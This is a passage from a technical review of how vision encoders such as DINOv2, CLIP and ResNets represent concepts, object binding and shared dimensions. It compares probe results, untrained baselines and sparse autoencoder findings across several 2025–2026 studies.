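In a control, a linear probe on the raw pixels of images shrunk to 32 by 32 reached a forward R² of 0.995, higher than with any of the encoders. Reverse R² was 0.17, close to the pretrained encoder's value but a higher share of the ceiling. The pretrained transformer therefore had far more linearly decodable position information than the one with random weights, but no more than the raw pixels.

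### Supervised, contrastive and self-supervised encoders

Kutluozen and colleagues used tuned probes to compare seven encoders on SVG-World. The encoders include DeiT, a transformer trained on ImageNet labels, so the table covers supervised as well as contrastive and self-supervised pretraining. Each cell lists the pretrained value, then the untrained value, both averaged over the two styles.

| Encoder | Forward R² | Reverse R² | Share of ceiling | Spectral concentration | Style transfer (correlation) |
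|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3-S | 0.86 / 0.45 | 0.26 / 0.02 | 0.38 / 0.04 | 0.27 / 0.03 | 0.47 / 0.09 |
| DINOv3-B | 0.91 / 0.66 | 0.19 / 0.02 | 0.31 / 0.04 | 0.26 / 0.03 | 0.46 / 0.10 |
| DINOv3-L | 0.91 / 0.74 | 0.17 / 0.02 | 0.26 / 0.05 | 0.24 / 0.02 | 0.48 / 0.06 |
| DINOv2-B | 0.91 / 0.58 | 0.22 / 0.03 | 0.35 / 0.05 | 0.26 / 0.04 | 0.34 / 0.07 |
| DeiT-B | 0.89 / 0.55 | 0.19 / 0.02 | 0.27 / 0.04 | 0.23 / 0.02 | 0.26 / 0.02 |
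| CLIP-B | 0.87 / 0.45 | 0.17 / 0.02 | 0.27 / 0.04 | 0.21 / 0.02 | 0.34 / 0.31 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.93 / 0.95 | 0.33 / 0.22 | 0.55 / 0.49 | 0.40 / 0.35 | 0.27 / 0.46 |

The pretrained transformers of similar size had similar reverse R² values. DeiT scored slightly higher than CLIP, which was pretrained on far more images, so this amount of position structure requires neither captions nor a huge dataset. The comparison also includes a supervised encoder, which the study by Uselis and colleagues lacked, but it does not test whether the directions for different concepts are perpendicular.

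Within the DINOv3 family, larger encoders had higher forward R² but lower reverse R². The positions were at least as easy to read from their representations but accounted for a smaller share of the variation in those representations. A lower reverse R² therefore does not always mean a worse encoder.

Pretraining does not consistently improve transfer between styles. Untrained CLIP transferred almost as well (correlation 0.31) as pretrained CLIP (0.34). Pretraining made the positions much easier to read within a style, but most of this improvement did not carry over to the other style. The untrained result comes from a single set of random weights, so another set might give a different value.

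The untrained ResNet-50 transferred better than its pretrained version, 0.46 against 0.27, and its forward R² was also slightly higher. The spatial structure built into convolution probably helps here, and a network can predict ImageNet labels without keeping an object's exact position. Kutluozen and colleagues leave the ResNet out of their main counts because its normalisation layers use averages collected during training, which the untrained network lacked. The result is still a clear exception to the claim that pretraining makes concept directions more stable across styles.

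### Face attributes in CelebA

The researchers also used 20,000 photographs from CelebA, a set of celebrity faces labelled with 40 yes-or-no attributes. The probes on these photographs used a fixed penalty, which may have lowered the untrained networks' forward R².

| Encoder | Forward R² | Reverse R² | Share of ceiling | Spectral concentration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3-B, class token | 0.39 / 0.07 | 0.17 / 0.07 | 0.28 / 0.07 | 0.15 / 0.02 |
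| DINOv3-B, patch average | 0.41 / 0.11 | 0.25 / 0.09 | 0.36 / 0.09 | 0.17 / 0.02 |
| CLIP-B | 0.41 / 0.12 | 0.19 / 0.11 | 0.28 / 0.11 | 0.16 / 0.03 |

Pretraining raised every score. As shares of their ceilings, the scores were close to those on SVG-World, so the earlier pattern does not depend on simple drawings. CLIP and the DINOv3 class token both reached 28% of their ceilings, which again suggests that captions made little difference to this measure. CelebA had no second style, so the experiment does not test whether the attribute directions are stable across styles.

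### Datasets where untrained networks score higher

On dSprites, 3D Shapes and MPI3D, the results were much less favourable to pretraining. In these tests, Kutluozen and colleagues gave each ordered concept, such as size, a number between 0 and 1. They represented angles and other cyclic concepts by a sine and a cosine, and left out unordered concepts, such as shape.

| Dataset and encoder | Forward R² | Reverse R² | Share of ceiling | Spectral concentration | Participation ratio |
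|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites, DINOv3-B | 0.42 / 0.16 | 0.09 / 0.61 | 0.11 / 0.74 | 0.08 / 0.41 | 4.4 / 1.9 |
| dSprites, CLIP-B | 0.30 / 0.04 | 0.17 / 0.09 | 0.25 / 0.20 | 0.12 / 0.14 | 6.1 / 18.7 |
| 3D Shapes, DINOv3-B | 0.96 / 0.96 | 0.11 / 0.67 | 0.15 / 0.72 | 0.26 / 0.24 | 8.7 / 3.8 |
| 3D Shapes, CLIP-B | 0.96 / 0.97 | 0.15 / 0.90 | 0.25 / 0.91 | 0.17 / 0.32 | 16.6 / 2.3 |
| MPI3D, DINOv3-B | 0.85 / 0.61 | 0.19 / 0.40 | 0.53 / 0.42 | 0.26 / 0.27 | 19.8 / 3.1 |
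| MPI3D, CLIP-B | 0.76 / 0.51 | 0.14 / 0.09 | 0.41 / 0.09 | 0.22 / 0.19 | 20.8 / 2.6 |

The participation ratio, (Σλ<sub>i</sub>)² / Σλ<sub>i</sub>², estimates how many directions the variance is spread over. It is 1 if all the variance lies in one direction and 10 if it is spread equally over ten. The embeddings of untrained DINOv3 on dSprites have a participation ratio of 1.9, so they are nearly one-dimensional.

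Reverse R² can be high even when forward R² is low. Suppose an embedding contains only the size of the shape. The concepts predict the embedding perfectly, so reverse R² is 1. A probe can recover size from the embedding but not the other four coordinates in the concept list (two for position and two for orientation), so the average forward R² is 0.2. In dSprites, a larger shape makes more of the image white, so an untrained network could easily end up with a dominant direction for size.

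The images in 3D Shapes provide another explanation for the high scores on that dataset. Raw pixels had a reverse R² of 0.84, probably because the colours of large surfaces account for much of the variation between images. A random network that changes its input little will therefore also score well. But a low participation ratio does not guarantee a high score. On MPI3D, the embeddings of untrained CLIP had a ratio of only 2.6 but a reverse R² of 0.09, so their dominant directions had little linear relation to the concepts.

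Some of these comparisons also depend on how the researchers encode the concepts. On 3D Shapes, untrained DINOv3 led by 0.56 when they treated hue as cyclic, but the pretrained encoder led by 0.08 when they numbered the values along a line. CLIP's result on MPI3D also changed direction with the encoding, but on dSprites untrained DINOv3 led with all three encodings they tried.

Kutluozen and colleagues also tested held-out combinations by removing half of the combinations of the two concepts with the most values. The scores were almost the same as the ordinary forward R². With DINOv3, the pretrained encoder scored 0.42 and the untrained one 0.17 on dSprites, and 0.85 and 0.61 on MPI3D. On 3D Shapes, the untrained encoder matched the pretrained one, with 0.96 and 0.95. Success on held-out combinations is therefore not always evidence of pretraining either, at least when the concepts are easy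 to read from the pixels.

### Why two measures disagree on dSprites

Uselis and colleagues found that every pretrained encoder they tested had a higher additive score on dSprites than an untrained transformer. This seems to conflict with the reverse R², which is 0.61 for untrained DINOv3 and 0.09 for the pretrained version, but the two measures treat the embeddings differently.

Reverse R² weights each direction by its variance. If one direction holds 90% of the variance and is linear in the concepts, it contributes 0.9 to the score. Because Uselis and colleagues projected and whitened the embeddings, their score weights every remaining direction equally. At most 49 directions remain on dSprites, and if all 49 do, the dominant one contributes only about 0.02.

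Whitening alone does not reverse the result. Spectral concentration also scales its directions to equal variance, yet untrained DINOv3 still scores 0.41, compared with 0.08 for the pretrained encoder. But this measure keeps only the five leading components on dSprites, so one dominant direction can still contribute a fifth of the score.

The two studies also represent the concepts differently. The additive score allows a separate vector for every value of a concept, so it can fit a curve. In the example with three positions, the additive score would be 1, while the reverse R² is 0.08. The additive score also included shape, which the main reverse R² analysis left out. When Kutluozen and colleagues added shape to their concept list, the untrained network's lead fell from 0.52 to 0.29.

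Finally, the studies used different untrained networks. Uselis and colleagues used a large CLIP transformer as their baseline, whereas the reversal on dSprites is for DINOv3. The other study's untrained CLIP network was smaller, but its embeddings did not lie almost entirely along one dimension, and its reverse R² was 0.09, compared with 0.17 for pretrained CLIP. Both studies therefore favour the pretrained encoder for CLIP. Calculating both scores for the same untrained networks and concepts would show how much of the remaining disagreement comes from the measures themselves.

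## Which image patches belong to the same object

Most of the concepts in the earlier tests described a single object or a whole image. When a scene contains several objects, an encoder also needs to represent which features belong together, which is called binding. For example, knowing that a scene contains red, blue, a square and a circle does not distinguish a red square and a blue circle from a blue square and a red circle.

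Additive structure does not solve this problem. If the embedding of a scene is a sum of concept vectors, both scenes give

u<sub>red</sub> + u<sub>square</sub> + u<sub>blue</sub> + u<sub>circle</sub>

An encoder could avoid the confusion by adding one vector for "red square" and another for "blue circle". A vision transformer could also keep the information in its patch tokens. If the model represents which patches belong to the same object, a readout can get each object's colour and shape from that object's patches.

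### A probe for pairs of patches

Li, Salehi and colleagues looked for this grouping in *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?* (2025). They froze pretrained transformers and trained a probe on pairs of patch embeddings, x and y. The probe estimates the probability that both patches show the same object as

p = σ(xᵀWy + b)

where W is a symmetric matrix of trainable weights, b is a trainable number, and σ turns the score into a probability. The probe has to multiply the two embeddings because a sum of separate scores for x and y cannot detect a match, as with same-different judgements.

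Suppose a photograph shows two identical cars, and each patch embedding has two numbers, the first for appearance and the second for the object. A wheel of the left car has the embedding (5, 1), its door has (1, 1), and the same wheel of the right car has (5, −1). The ordinary dot product is 24 for the two wheels and 6 for the left car's wheel and door, so it groups the wheels, which belong to different cars. If W keeps only the second number, the score is −1 for the two wheels and 1 for the left car's wheel and door, so it correctly groups the patches from the same car.

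Li and colleagues used ADE20K, a set of photographs with the objects outlined. They sampled 64 patches from each photograph and trained the probe on pairs of these patches. Always answering "different objects" would be correct for 72.6% of pairs. The probe reached about 90% accuracy on the best layer of DINOv2-Large, about 85% on CLIP and 84.2% on a supervised ImageNet transformer. It therefore made about 64% fewer errors than the constant answer with DINOv2, and about 42% fewer with the supervised transformer. It did much worse on MAE, the transformer trained to reconstruct hidden patches.

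The gap between DINOv2 and CLIP may partly reflect image resolution. DINOv2 divided each photograph into 1,369 patches and CLIP into 256, so CLIP's patches were more likely to contain parts of several objects.

Li and colleagues also made a test image with two identical red cars, another model of red car and a red boat. The probe became better at separating the objects up to the middle layers of DINOv2. In later layers it increasingly treated all the red cars as one object, and the position of each patch became harder to read. Separating identical copies requires position information, because a transformer gives identical patches the same output unless their position vectors differ.

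### The argument from pretraining objectives

Li and colleagues conclude that transformers acquire binding through particular pretraining objectives, and that it does not follow trivially from the architecture. The first version of their paper drew the same conclusion from a different ranking of objectives. It reported reliable binding in DINO, CLIP and MAE, and much weaker binding in supervised transformers. In the later version, the supervised transformer does well and MAE is the weak one.

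MAE scores low despite having much the same architecture as the other transformers, so neither that architecture nor pretraining alone guarantees a high score. But Li and colleagues did not test an untrained transformer, which they would need to measure the architecture's contribution. Even with random weights, patch embeddings contain information about position and appearance, and either could allow a probe to score above 72.6%.

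DINOv2 and CLIP also learned from more than 100 times as many images as MAE. The supervised transformer is a closer match for MAE because both learned from ImageNet, although many supervised transformers use the larger ImageNet set. The comparison therefore suggests that the objective matters, but it does not separate the objective's effect from that of the data.

The missing controls are easy to add. *Shape-based Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers* (2026) trains linear probes on a related task, separating the main object from the background. It includes randomly initialised versions of all its models and a probe that uses only position.

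### Shuffling the binding signal

To test whether the encoder uses this information, Li and colleagues also ran an ablation on layer 18 of DINOv2-Large. They took the part of each patch embedding that the probe uses and shuffled it among the patches of the image. They then retrained linear readouts to label patches by class (semantic segmentation) and to separate individual objects (instance segmentation). In another condition, instead of shuffling this part of the embedding, they replaced it with its average over each object, using the correct outlines.

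| | Unchanged | Half shuffled | All shuffled | Object averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic segmentation accuracy | 44.1% | 41.0% | 39.2% | 43.6% |
| Instance segmentation accuracy | 35.1% | 31.4% | 28.2% | 37.0% |
| DINO training loss | 0.618 | 0.659 | 0.675 | – |

Shuffling reduced instance accuracy by about a fifth and semantic accuracy by about a ninth. The larger drop in instance accuracy fits a signal that distinguishes individual objects. Shuffling also raised the DINO training loss, which suggests that the signal helps the encoder meet its training objective.

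However, the ablation does not include a control that shuffles an equally large part of the embedding that the probe does not use. The shuffled part may also contain information about class or position, and losing that could explain some of the damage. Li and colleagues describe the rise in loss as indirect evidence. The improvement from object averages shows that better grouping would help a segmentation readout, but not that DINOv2 itself uses the grouping.

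In the middle layers, pairs of patches with higher same-object scores tended to receive more attention in the next layer. The link was modest, with correlations of 0.16 and 0.20 in the reported examples.

### How distance affects the probe

Two random patches of the same object are usually close together, so a probe can score well by grouping nearby patches. Singal (2026), in *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon*, tested how the probe's output changes with distance. For pairs from the same object, the probability of "same" fell as the patches moved apart, following the curve

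P(d) = a e<sup>−d/λ</sup> + c

Here d is the distance in patches, λ sets how quickly the probability falls, and c is the level it approaches. With DINOv3 on COCO, another set of photographs with object outlines, the probability fell from 0.69 for the nearest pairs to 0.44 beyond 15 patches. The fitted values were λ ≈ 5.5 and c ≈ 0.43, so the part that depends on distance halves about every four patches.

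In ADE20K, the probe recognised 97.5% of same-object pairs within objects of two to four patches, but only 61.6% within objects of at least 64 patches. Much of this gap arises because large objects contain more pairs of patches that are far apart. When Singal compared pairs at the same distance, object size made little difference.

The result did not depend on the probe's capacity. The table shows how much the probability fell from nearby pairs (under 4 patches apart) to distant pairs (over 15) for three kinds of probe.

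| Probe | DINOv2 | DINOv3 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, on the products of matching embedding numbers | 0.32 | 0.33 |
| Bilinear, as in the formula above | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| Small non-linear network | 0.36 | 0.44 |

Singal concludes that the fall is a property of the representation. But all three probes learned from photographs in which nearby patches more often belong together, and Singal does not report matching the distances in their training pairs, so all three could have learned to use position as a cue. Singal lists position information and the statistics of the training objects among the possible causes and does not claim to have separated them.

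The level c is also hard to interpret. Singal argues that c shows a binding signal that proximity cannot explain, because the probability does not fall to chance. But a probe that used only distance would also level off above zero if some distant pairs in its training data belonged to the same object. Pairs from different objects at the same distance would be a better comparison.

Class membership has a clearer effect. After matching for distance, the probes rejected pairs from two objects of the same class 12.6 percentage points less often than pairs from objects of different classes. For a classifier based on cosine similarity, the gap was only 4.8 points with DINOv2 and 6.0 points with DINOv3. Singal takes this difference as evidence that the probe does more than compare features. A trained probe could also produce the larger gap by learning that patches of different classes must come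 from different objects, which helps with the task but can't separate two objects of the same class, such as two cars.

### Identical shapes and broken outlines

*I Walk the Line* (Tartaglini and Lepori, 2026) uses images that each contain two copies of the same randomly shaped blob, so class and appearance can't help tell the objects apart. A probe of the same form judges whether two patches come from the same copy. The study covers DINO, DINOv2, MAE, CLIP and supervised ImageNet transformers.

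The researchers tested the probes on intact blobs and on two scrambled versions. In one version, they rotated each patch in place. In the other, they shuffled each object's patches among its positions. Both changes break the continuous outline but leave the set of positions unchanged. The probes generally did better on intact blobs, so the representations depend partly on continuous outlines. The probes also scored far above the 50.1% majority baseline on the scrambled versions, so much of their success came from other cues, such as proximity.

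Tartaglini and Lepori then searched for attention heads, the separate attention calculations within a layer, that respond to continuous outlines. They moved one patch on a blob's edge in and out of alignment and measured how much attention it received from its neighbours. Heads that responded strongly to alignment appeared with every type of pretraining (supervised, contrastive and self-supervised), mostly in the first four layers. Replacing the output of the five strongest heads with its average often reduced probe accuracy more for intact blobs than for scrambled ones. The study includes no untrained transformer, so it remains uncertain whether these heads come from pretraining or architecture.

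### Separating two objects of the same category

*Objects as Addresses* (2026) presents a stricter test. It reconstructed Li and colleagues' sampling of pairs and found that only 1.0% of the pairs came from two objects of the same category. A probe could therefore score about 90% while failing on these pairs, where category doesn't help tell the objects apart.

The new test uses only pairs of patches from objects of the same category, and it matches same-object and different-object pairs for distance and direction. For example, it includes as many pairs from different zebras that are three rows and one column apart as pairs from the same zebra with that separation. The score is AUC, the probability that a random same-object pair scores higher than a random different-object pair, where chance is 0.5. On COCO, proximity alone reached 0.79 before matching and fell to chance afterward.

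The study compared eight pretrained transformers without training a binding probe. The cosine similarity of patch embeddings gave AUCs of only 0.55 to 0.63. Comparing queries and keys, the vectors that determine a head's attention weights, gave AUCs of 0.62 to 0.81 in the best head of each model. Differences in distance and category cannot explain these results, so the transformers represent something about individual objects.

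Vision encoders still seem to rely partly on position to group patches by object. In one DINOv2 head, patches of the same object tended to attend to a common region, even when they looked different. In a photograph with identical zebras pasted into it, each copy's patches attended to a different region. Moving one zebra moved its region and barely affected the other's. In the same head, a quadratic function of position explained 91% of the variation in the average key across the image. Editing the part of the query that interacts with this pattern redirected the head's attention towards another object.

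MAE seems to have some binding signal, though it may be weaker or harder to find than DINOv2's. It was one of the eight transformers whose best heads scored at least 0.62 on the stricter test. A head compares a query and a key with a calculation of almost the same form as the probe's xᵀWy, so a suitable probe on the right layer should find some of the signal. Singal concluded that MAE has almost no binding signal because its AUC on COCO was only 0.54, compared with 0.85 for CLIP, but that result came from one probe on one layer of MAE.

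### Shapes and positions in whole-image embeddings

Information in the patches does not always reach the embedding of the whole image. *Global Geometry Is Not Enough for Vision Representations* (Chung and Kim, 2026) tested this with 21 pretrained encoders. A query image might show a red circle on the left and a green square on the right. The correct match shows a circle on the left and a square on the right in two new colours. Two of the three wrong answers swap the shapes, and the third repeats one shape on both sides. The encoder's answer is the image whose embedding has the highest cosine similarity to the query's.

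| Encoder | Architecture | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Barlow Twins | ResNet-50 | 44.6% |
| VICReg | ResNet-50 | 43.6% |
| SwAV | ResNet-50 | 34.0% |
| DINOv2 | ViT-B | 30.2% |
| DINO | ViT-B | 19.6% |
| MAE | ViT-B | 18.2% |
| ConvNeXt, supervised | Convolutional | 14.6% |
| CLIP | ViT-B/16 | 13.8% |

Random guessing gives 25% accuracy. An encoder that records the shapes but not their positions can reach 33%, because this information rules out the image with the repeated shape and leaves a random choice among the other three. Only Barlow Twins and VICReg clearly exceed 33%. Both use self-supervised objectives that discourage different embedding dimensions from carrying the same information.

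CLIP's score is too far below 25% to be random guessing over 500 trials, so something must have biased it towards wrong answers. Colour could be the cause, because Chung and Kim exclude the query's colours from the correct image but do not say whether they also exclude them from the wrong ones.

A second test measured whether encoders could detect when two images had the same arrangement of shapes in different colours. Half of the "different" pairs swapped the shapes and half introduced a new shape. Barlow Twins, VICReg and SwAV all scored exactly 75%, the score an encoder would get by detecting every new shape and missing every swap. Even the best encoders may therefore only weakly encode which shape was where, at least in a form that cosine similarity can detect.

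Chung and Kim attribute the ranking to pretraining objectives, but the top four encoders are all ResNet-50s. The untrained ResNet-50 in the SVG-World experiment retained object positions as well as its pretrained version did, so architecture could contribute here too. ConvNeXt's low score shows that convolution alone does not ensure a high one. Barlow Twins and VICReg outperformed SwAV, which has the same architecture, and this is better evidence that the objective has an effect. The fourth ResNet-50 is labeled SimCLR, but the paper's list of model files gives standard ResNet-50 weights that normally come from supervised training, so its score of 31.2% is weak evidence about contrastive pretraining.

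The study mainly tested whether the overall geometry of an encoder's embeddings predicts binding, and found that the measures it tried did not. The participation ratio had zero correlation with accuracy, and two measures of how evenly the embeddings vary did little better. Chung and Kim found a correlation of 0.65 between accuracy and a different property, the number of independent ways small pixel changes affect the embedding. But all four ResNets score high on this property. Among the 16 transformers alone, the published scores give a correlation of about −0.2, so the property may mostly distinguish ResNets from transformers.

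### Attributes and objects in CLIP

CLIP's weakness on this test resembles a better-known problem with matching images to captions. Given a picture of a red square and a blue circle, CLIP may not score the correct caption higher than "a blue square and a red circle". *Does CLIP Bind Concepts?* (Lewis et al.) found that CLIP could combine concepts for a single object, but that its performance dropped sharply when it had to match concepts to the right objects in a scene with several. Researchers compare this behaviour to a bag of words, which lists the words in a text without their order.

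A probe trained on CLIP's patch tokens nevertheless recovers much of the information about which patches belong together. The two findings are compatible because the probe learns how to compare two separate tokens, whereas caption matching compresses the whole picture into one vector and compares it with a text vector by cosine similarity. Grouping patches is also only part of the problem, and Li and colleagues did not test whether CLIP assigns the right colour to each group.

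The compressed vector may not be the only place where CLIP loses track of which attribute belongs to which object. *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh, 2025) reports that CLIP ignores this pairing when it matches images with text, but not when the test uses only images or only text. Each embedding therefore keeps at least some information about the pairing, and the failure arises partly because the image and text encoders do not represent that information in a way that cosine similarity can match.

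*How can embedding models bind concepts?* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion. It finds that CLIP's embeddings contain information about individual objects, but that CLIP combines attributes into objects in a way that is too complex to generalise to new combinations or to align between images and text. Pairs of image and text encoders trained from scratch did generalise when their training data covered enough combinations. A model with two separate encoders can therefore learn binding that generalises, although pretraining on hundreds of millions of captioned images does not guarantee it.

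## Concept dimensions found without labels

Most of the earlier tests began with a list of concepts and a label for every image, so they could detect only the concepts on the list. If an encoder groups photographs by whether the object would fit in a hand, a colour probe will miss it. This also affects comparisons with untrained networks, because a random network that organises images by an unlabelled property will seem to have no organisation.

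Unsupervised methods first extract recurring patterns from the embeddings. Researchers then look at the images whose embeddings contain each pattern to work out what it represents.

### Extracting dimensions from similarities

In *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026) applied this approach to 162 models: 99 convolutional networks, 51 transformers and 12 networks of other designs. One was an untrained ResNet, and the rest were trained with supervised, contrastive or self-supervised methods. Each model processed 22,248 photographs, 12 from each of 1,854 object categories.

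The coordinates of one model's embedding have no counterparts in another's, so the researchers worked with the similarities between images instead. For images with embeddings z<sub>i</sub> and z<sub>j</sub>, the similarity is

S<sub>ij</sub> = exp(−‖z<sub>i</sub> − z<sub>j</sub>‖² / 2σ²)

which is 1 for identical embeddings and close to 0 for distant ones. The number σ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. For each model, Mahner and colleagues then looked for a table W of non-negative numbers, with a row for each image and 50 columns, such that

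S ≈ WWᵀ

Each column is a dimension, and its numbers, called loadings, show how strongly each image belongs to that dimension. The example below uses invented loadings for three images and two dimensions.

| | Dimension 1 | Dimension 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Tomato | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Bread | 0.8 | 0 |
| Fire engine | 0 | 0.7 |

The estimated similarity of two images is the sum of the products of their loadings on each dimension. It is 0.64 for the tomato and the bread, 0.35 for the tomato and the fire engine, and 0 for the bread and the fire engine. Someone who saw many images with high loadings on each dimension might name the dimensions "food" and "red". No loading is negative, so one dimension cannot cancel the similarity that another adds, which makes each dimension easier to interpret.

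### Scoring how widely models share a dimension

Every dimension is a list of loadings for the same photographs, so dimensions from different models are directly comparable. Mahner and colleagues measured the agreement between two dimensions by the squared cosine of their lists, which is 1 if the lists are proportional. They calculated a dimension's "universality" as follows:

1. Pair the 50 dimensions of its model with the 50 dimensions of another model, using each once, so that total agreement is as high as possible.
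2. Shuffle the images in the other model 1,000 times and repeat the pairing. Let a be the agreement that only 5% of the shuffled versions exceed.
3. Convert the real agreement s to (s − a) / (1 − a), and count negative results as zero.
4. Repeat this for all the other models and average the results.

If s is 0.4 and a is 0.1, for example, the score for that pair of models is 0.33.

The 8,100 dimensions scored between almost 0 and 0.54, with an average of 0.196. The practical maximum is 0.84, the median agreement when the extraction was repeated on a single model from different random starting points. Even the most widely shared dimensions are therefore far from universal in the ordinary sense.

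### What the shared dimensions represent

Mahner and colleagues showed people the 64 images with the highest loadings on each of 1,059 representative dimensions. The participants judged whether the images shared a meaning (such as "animals"), an appearance (such as a colour or texture), both or neither. Of the least widely shared dimensions, 78% had no clear theme, compared with 4% of the most widely shared. Images for 80% of the most widely shared dimensions had a common meaning, with or without a common appearance. The labels are somewhat noisy. When the researchers split the participants into two groups, the groups' majority labels agreed in 57% of cases on average.

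Two checks that did not use these labels showed the same pattern. In the first, about 78% of the variation in loadings was between object categories for the most widely shared tenth of dimensions, while for the least widely shared tenth about 71% was between photographs of the same category. In the second, the better a language model's representations of the category names predicted a dimension's loadings, the more widely the vision models shared that dimension (correlation 0.62). There was no such relationship for predictions from simple image statistics, such as brightness and edges.

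The shared dimensions are no more important within each model than dimensions that few other models have. Removing one of either kind reduced the fit to the model's similarities by about the same amount.

The results are also more informative about object categories than about properties that cut across them. When Mahner and colleagues repeated the analysis within one category at a time, agreement between models was barely above chance, although 12 photographs may be too few to detect agreement. They did not test held-out combinations, so a shared "food" dimension may not work for foods in unfamiliar colours or settings.

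### Agreement among untrained networks

Mahner and colleagues tested how much of the agreement depends on training by running the same analysis on random noise, on the first 50 principal components of the pixels, and on randomly initialised versions of the 79 distinct architectures in their collection.

| Source of the dimensions | Compared with | Average universality |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise | The 162 models | 0.030 |
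| Pixels | The 162 models | 0.031 |
| Untrained networks | The 162 models | 0.047 |
| The 162 models | One another | 0.196 |
| Untrained networks | One another | 0.223 |

Noise scored slightly above zero because about 5% of comparisons exceed the threshold by chance. Pixels did no better than noise, and untrained networks did only a little better. Yet the untrained networks agreed with one another about as much as the trained models did.

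Agreement alone is not evidence of learning, because all the networks process the same photographs. If two untrained networks both place bright photographs close together, they share a dimension that neither has learned. The trained models agree on dimensions that are mostly missing from the untrained ones, which is better evidence of learning.

The untrained networks differed only in architecture and random weights, while the trained models also differed in the tasks and images they were trained on, so the scores of 0.223 and 0.196 do not show that untrained networks agree more in general. Mahner and colleagues report how well the pixels agree with the trained models but not with the untrained ones, so it is unclear whether the untrained networks' shared dimensions come from simple image properties or from something their designs have in common.

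These dimensions have some relation to human judgement. In a large existing dataset, people saw three objects at a time and chose the odd one out. Untrained networks predicted 35.2% of the choices and trained networks 43.8%, where chance is 33.3%. But untrained networks predicted the choices better when their dimensions were more common among other untrained networks (correlation 0.67). This correlation did not appear for recordings from the inferior temporal cortex of monkeys, which untrained networks also predicted much less well than trained ones.

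Earlier layers provide further evidence that models can share dimensions that are not purely semantic. One-tenth of the way through the trained models, average universality was 0.377, almost twice as high as in the final embeddings, but participants judged only 3% of the dimensions at that depth to have a purely semantic theme. Each depth has its own comparison group, so the universality scores are not strictly comparable across depths.

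### Effects of architecture, objective and data

Mahner and colleagues conclude that no single design choice explains universality. The evidence for this conclusion is strongest in the case of architecture. Among 64 models trained to classify the same ImageNet photographs, architecture type accounted for an estimated 7% of the variation in average scores, which was not statistically significant. The uncertainty allows for an effect of up to 29%.

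The training objective mattered clearly in one comparison of 25 ResNet-50s, which were trained on the same images for different tasks, such as recognising objects, estimating depth and removing noise. The kind of task accounted for about 60% of the variation between encoders. Training on object and scene recognition produced the most widely shared dimensions, and training on two-dimensional tasks such as removing noise produced the least widely shared.

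Other comparisons of objectives involved few models. Among ten self-supervised ResNet-50s, those trained with contrastive objectives scored higher than those trained with objectives such as predicting an image's rotation. Among nine transformers trained on the same 15 million images, those trained with CLIP's objective scored lower than those trained with SimCLR's. Neither difference was significant after correction for multiple tests, but with so few models a real effect could easily go undetected.

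Changing the training data from the standard ImageNet to the larger version made no detectable difference. Seven CLIP transformers trained on different web datasets also had unusually similar scores. But they were compared with random groups of seven models, which also differ in architecture and objective, so some extra similarity among the CLIP models is expected.

Training on much narrower data did seem to reduce universality. In four versions of AlexNet that differed only in their training images, universality was 0.056 after training on faces, 0.086 on scenes, 0.102 on varied photographs of objects and 0.106 on ImageNet. The face dataset was more than twice the size of ImageNet, so a lack of images does not explain its low score. The face network and the ResNets trained on two-dimensional tasks, which scored about 0.05, were little higher than the untrained networks' average of 0.047.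 Evidently, not all training produces the shared dimensions. Training on varied images, or on a task that requires recognising objects, seems to be more effective.

Training on human judgements can also increase universality. Of nine models trained further to make their similarities more human-like, eight scored higher than their original versions. The average score rose from 0.203 to 0.258.

### Sparse autoencoders

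Fifty dimensions can give only a coarse description of an encoder. A sparse autoencoder breaks each embedding down much more finely. It is a small network that turns an embedding x into a longer list of numbers z, most of them zero, and then reconstructs the embedding as

x ≈ Dᵀz + b

Here D is a dictionary in which each row is the vector for one unit of the autoencoder, and b is a constant vector. Training makes the reconstruction accurate while keeping only a few units active for each embedding. For example, the autoencoder might rebuild the embedding of a brown rabbit from one vector for "rabbit" and another for "brown". Training uses no concept labels, so researchers have to infer what each unit represents from the images that activate it. Training may split one concept across several units, or merge two concepts that often occur together into one unit.

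### A dictionary of 32,000 units for DINOv2

In *Into the Rabbit Hull*, Fel, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a sparse autoencoder on the tokens of a mid-sized DINOv2 transformer. Each token is a list of 768 numbers, which the autoencoder approximates by combining at most eight vectors from a dictionary of 32,000. These approximations reproduce more than 88% of the variation in the tokens.

A researcher listing labels would probably miss some of the units. For many ImageNet classes, the units most useful for classification include one that is active almost everywhere except on the object. This unit stops responding when researchers remove the object from the image, so it is not simply a background detector. The 50 units most useful for segmentation all respond along object outlines. Units for estimating depth respond to converging lines, shadows, or changes from fine to coarse texture.

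Fel and colleagues compared the DINOv2 dictionary with random vectors and with vectors arranged to overlap as little as possible. Most of the dictionary's vectors are nearly perpendicular to one another, but some form tight clusters, and some pairs point in opposite directions. The dictionary has more pairs of strongly similar vectors than either baseline and concentrates more of its variation in a few directions.

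These differences do not show what pretraining contributes. The method requires every dictionary vector to be a weighted average of real DINOv2 tokens, and tokens from any transformer are likely to be more alike than random vectors. Untrained transformers can also have embeddings that vary mostly along a few directions, as the dSprites results showed. A dictionary trained on an untrained DINOv2 would be a better baseline.

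Fel and colleagues link some of the geometry to the architecture. They suggest that the normalisation layers, which rescale each token, contribute to the uneven spread of directions. They also point to attention, where each head averages vectors using non-negative weights that add up to 1, so the result must lie in the region between those vectors. The layer then adds the heads' results. Fel and colleagues propose that a token is a sum of such averages, with one head's contribution near "rabbit" among the animals, another's near "brown" among the colours and a third's near "fluffy" among the textures. They call this the Minkowski Representation Hypothesis and present it as a working hypothesis.

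If each contribution were exactly one of these landmark vectors, the token would be a sum of one vector per concept value, as in linear factorisation. The restriction on the weights applies to every transformer of this kind, including one with random parameters. It could help explain why concepts combine by addition, but it cannot explain why one of the landmarks represents a rabbit, which depends on the model's parameters and so presumably on training.

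### Random dictionaries and untrained encoders

Researchers can replace either the dictionary or the encoder with a random version, and the two tests answer different questions.

| Encoder | Dictionary | What a high score would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | Random | The score does not depend on learning the dictionary |
| Untrained | Trained | The score does not depend on pretraining the encoder |

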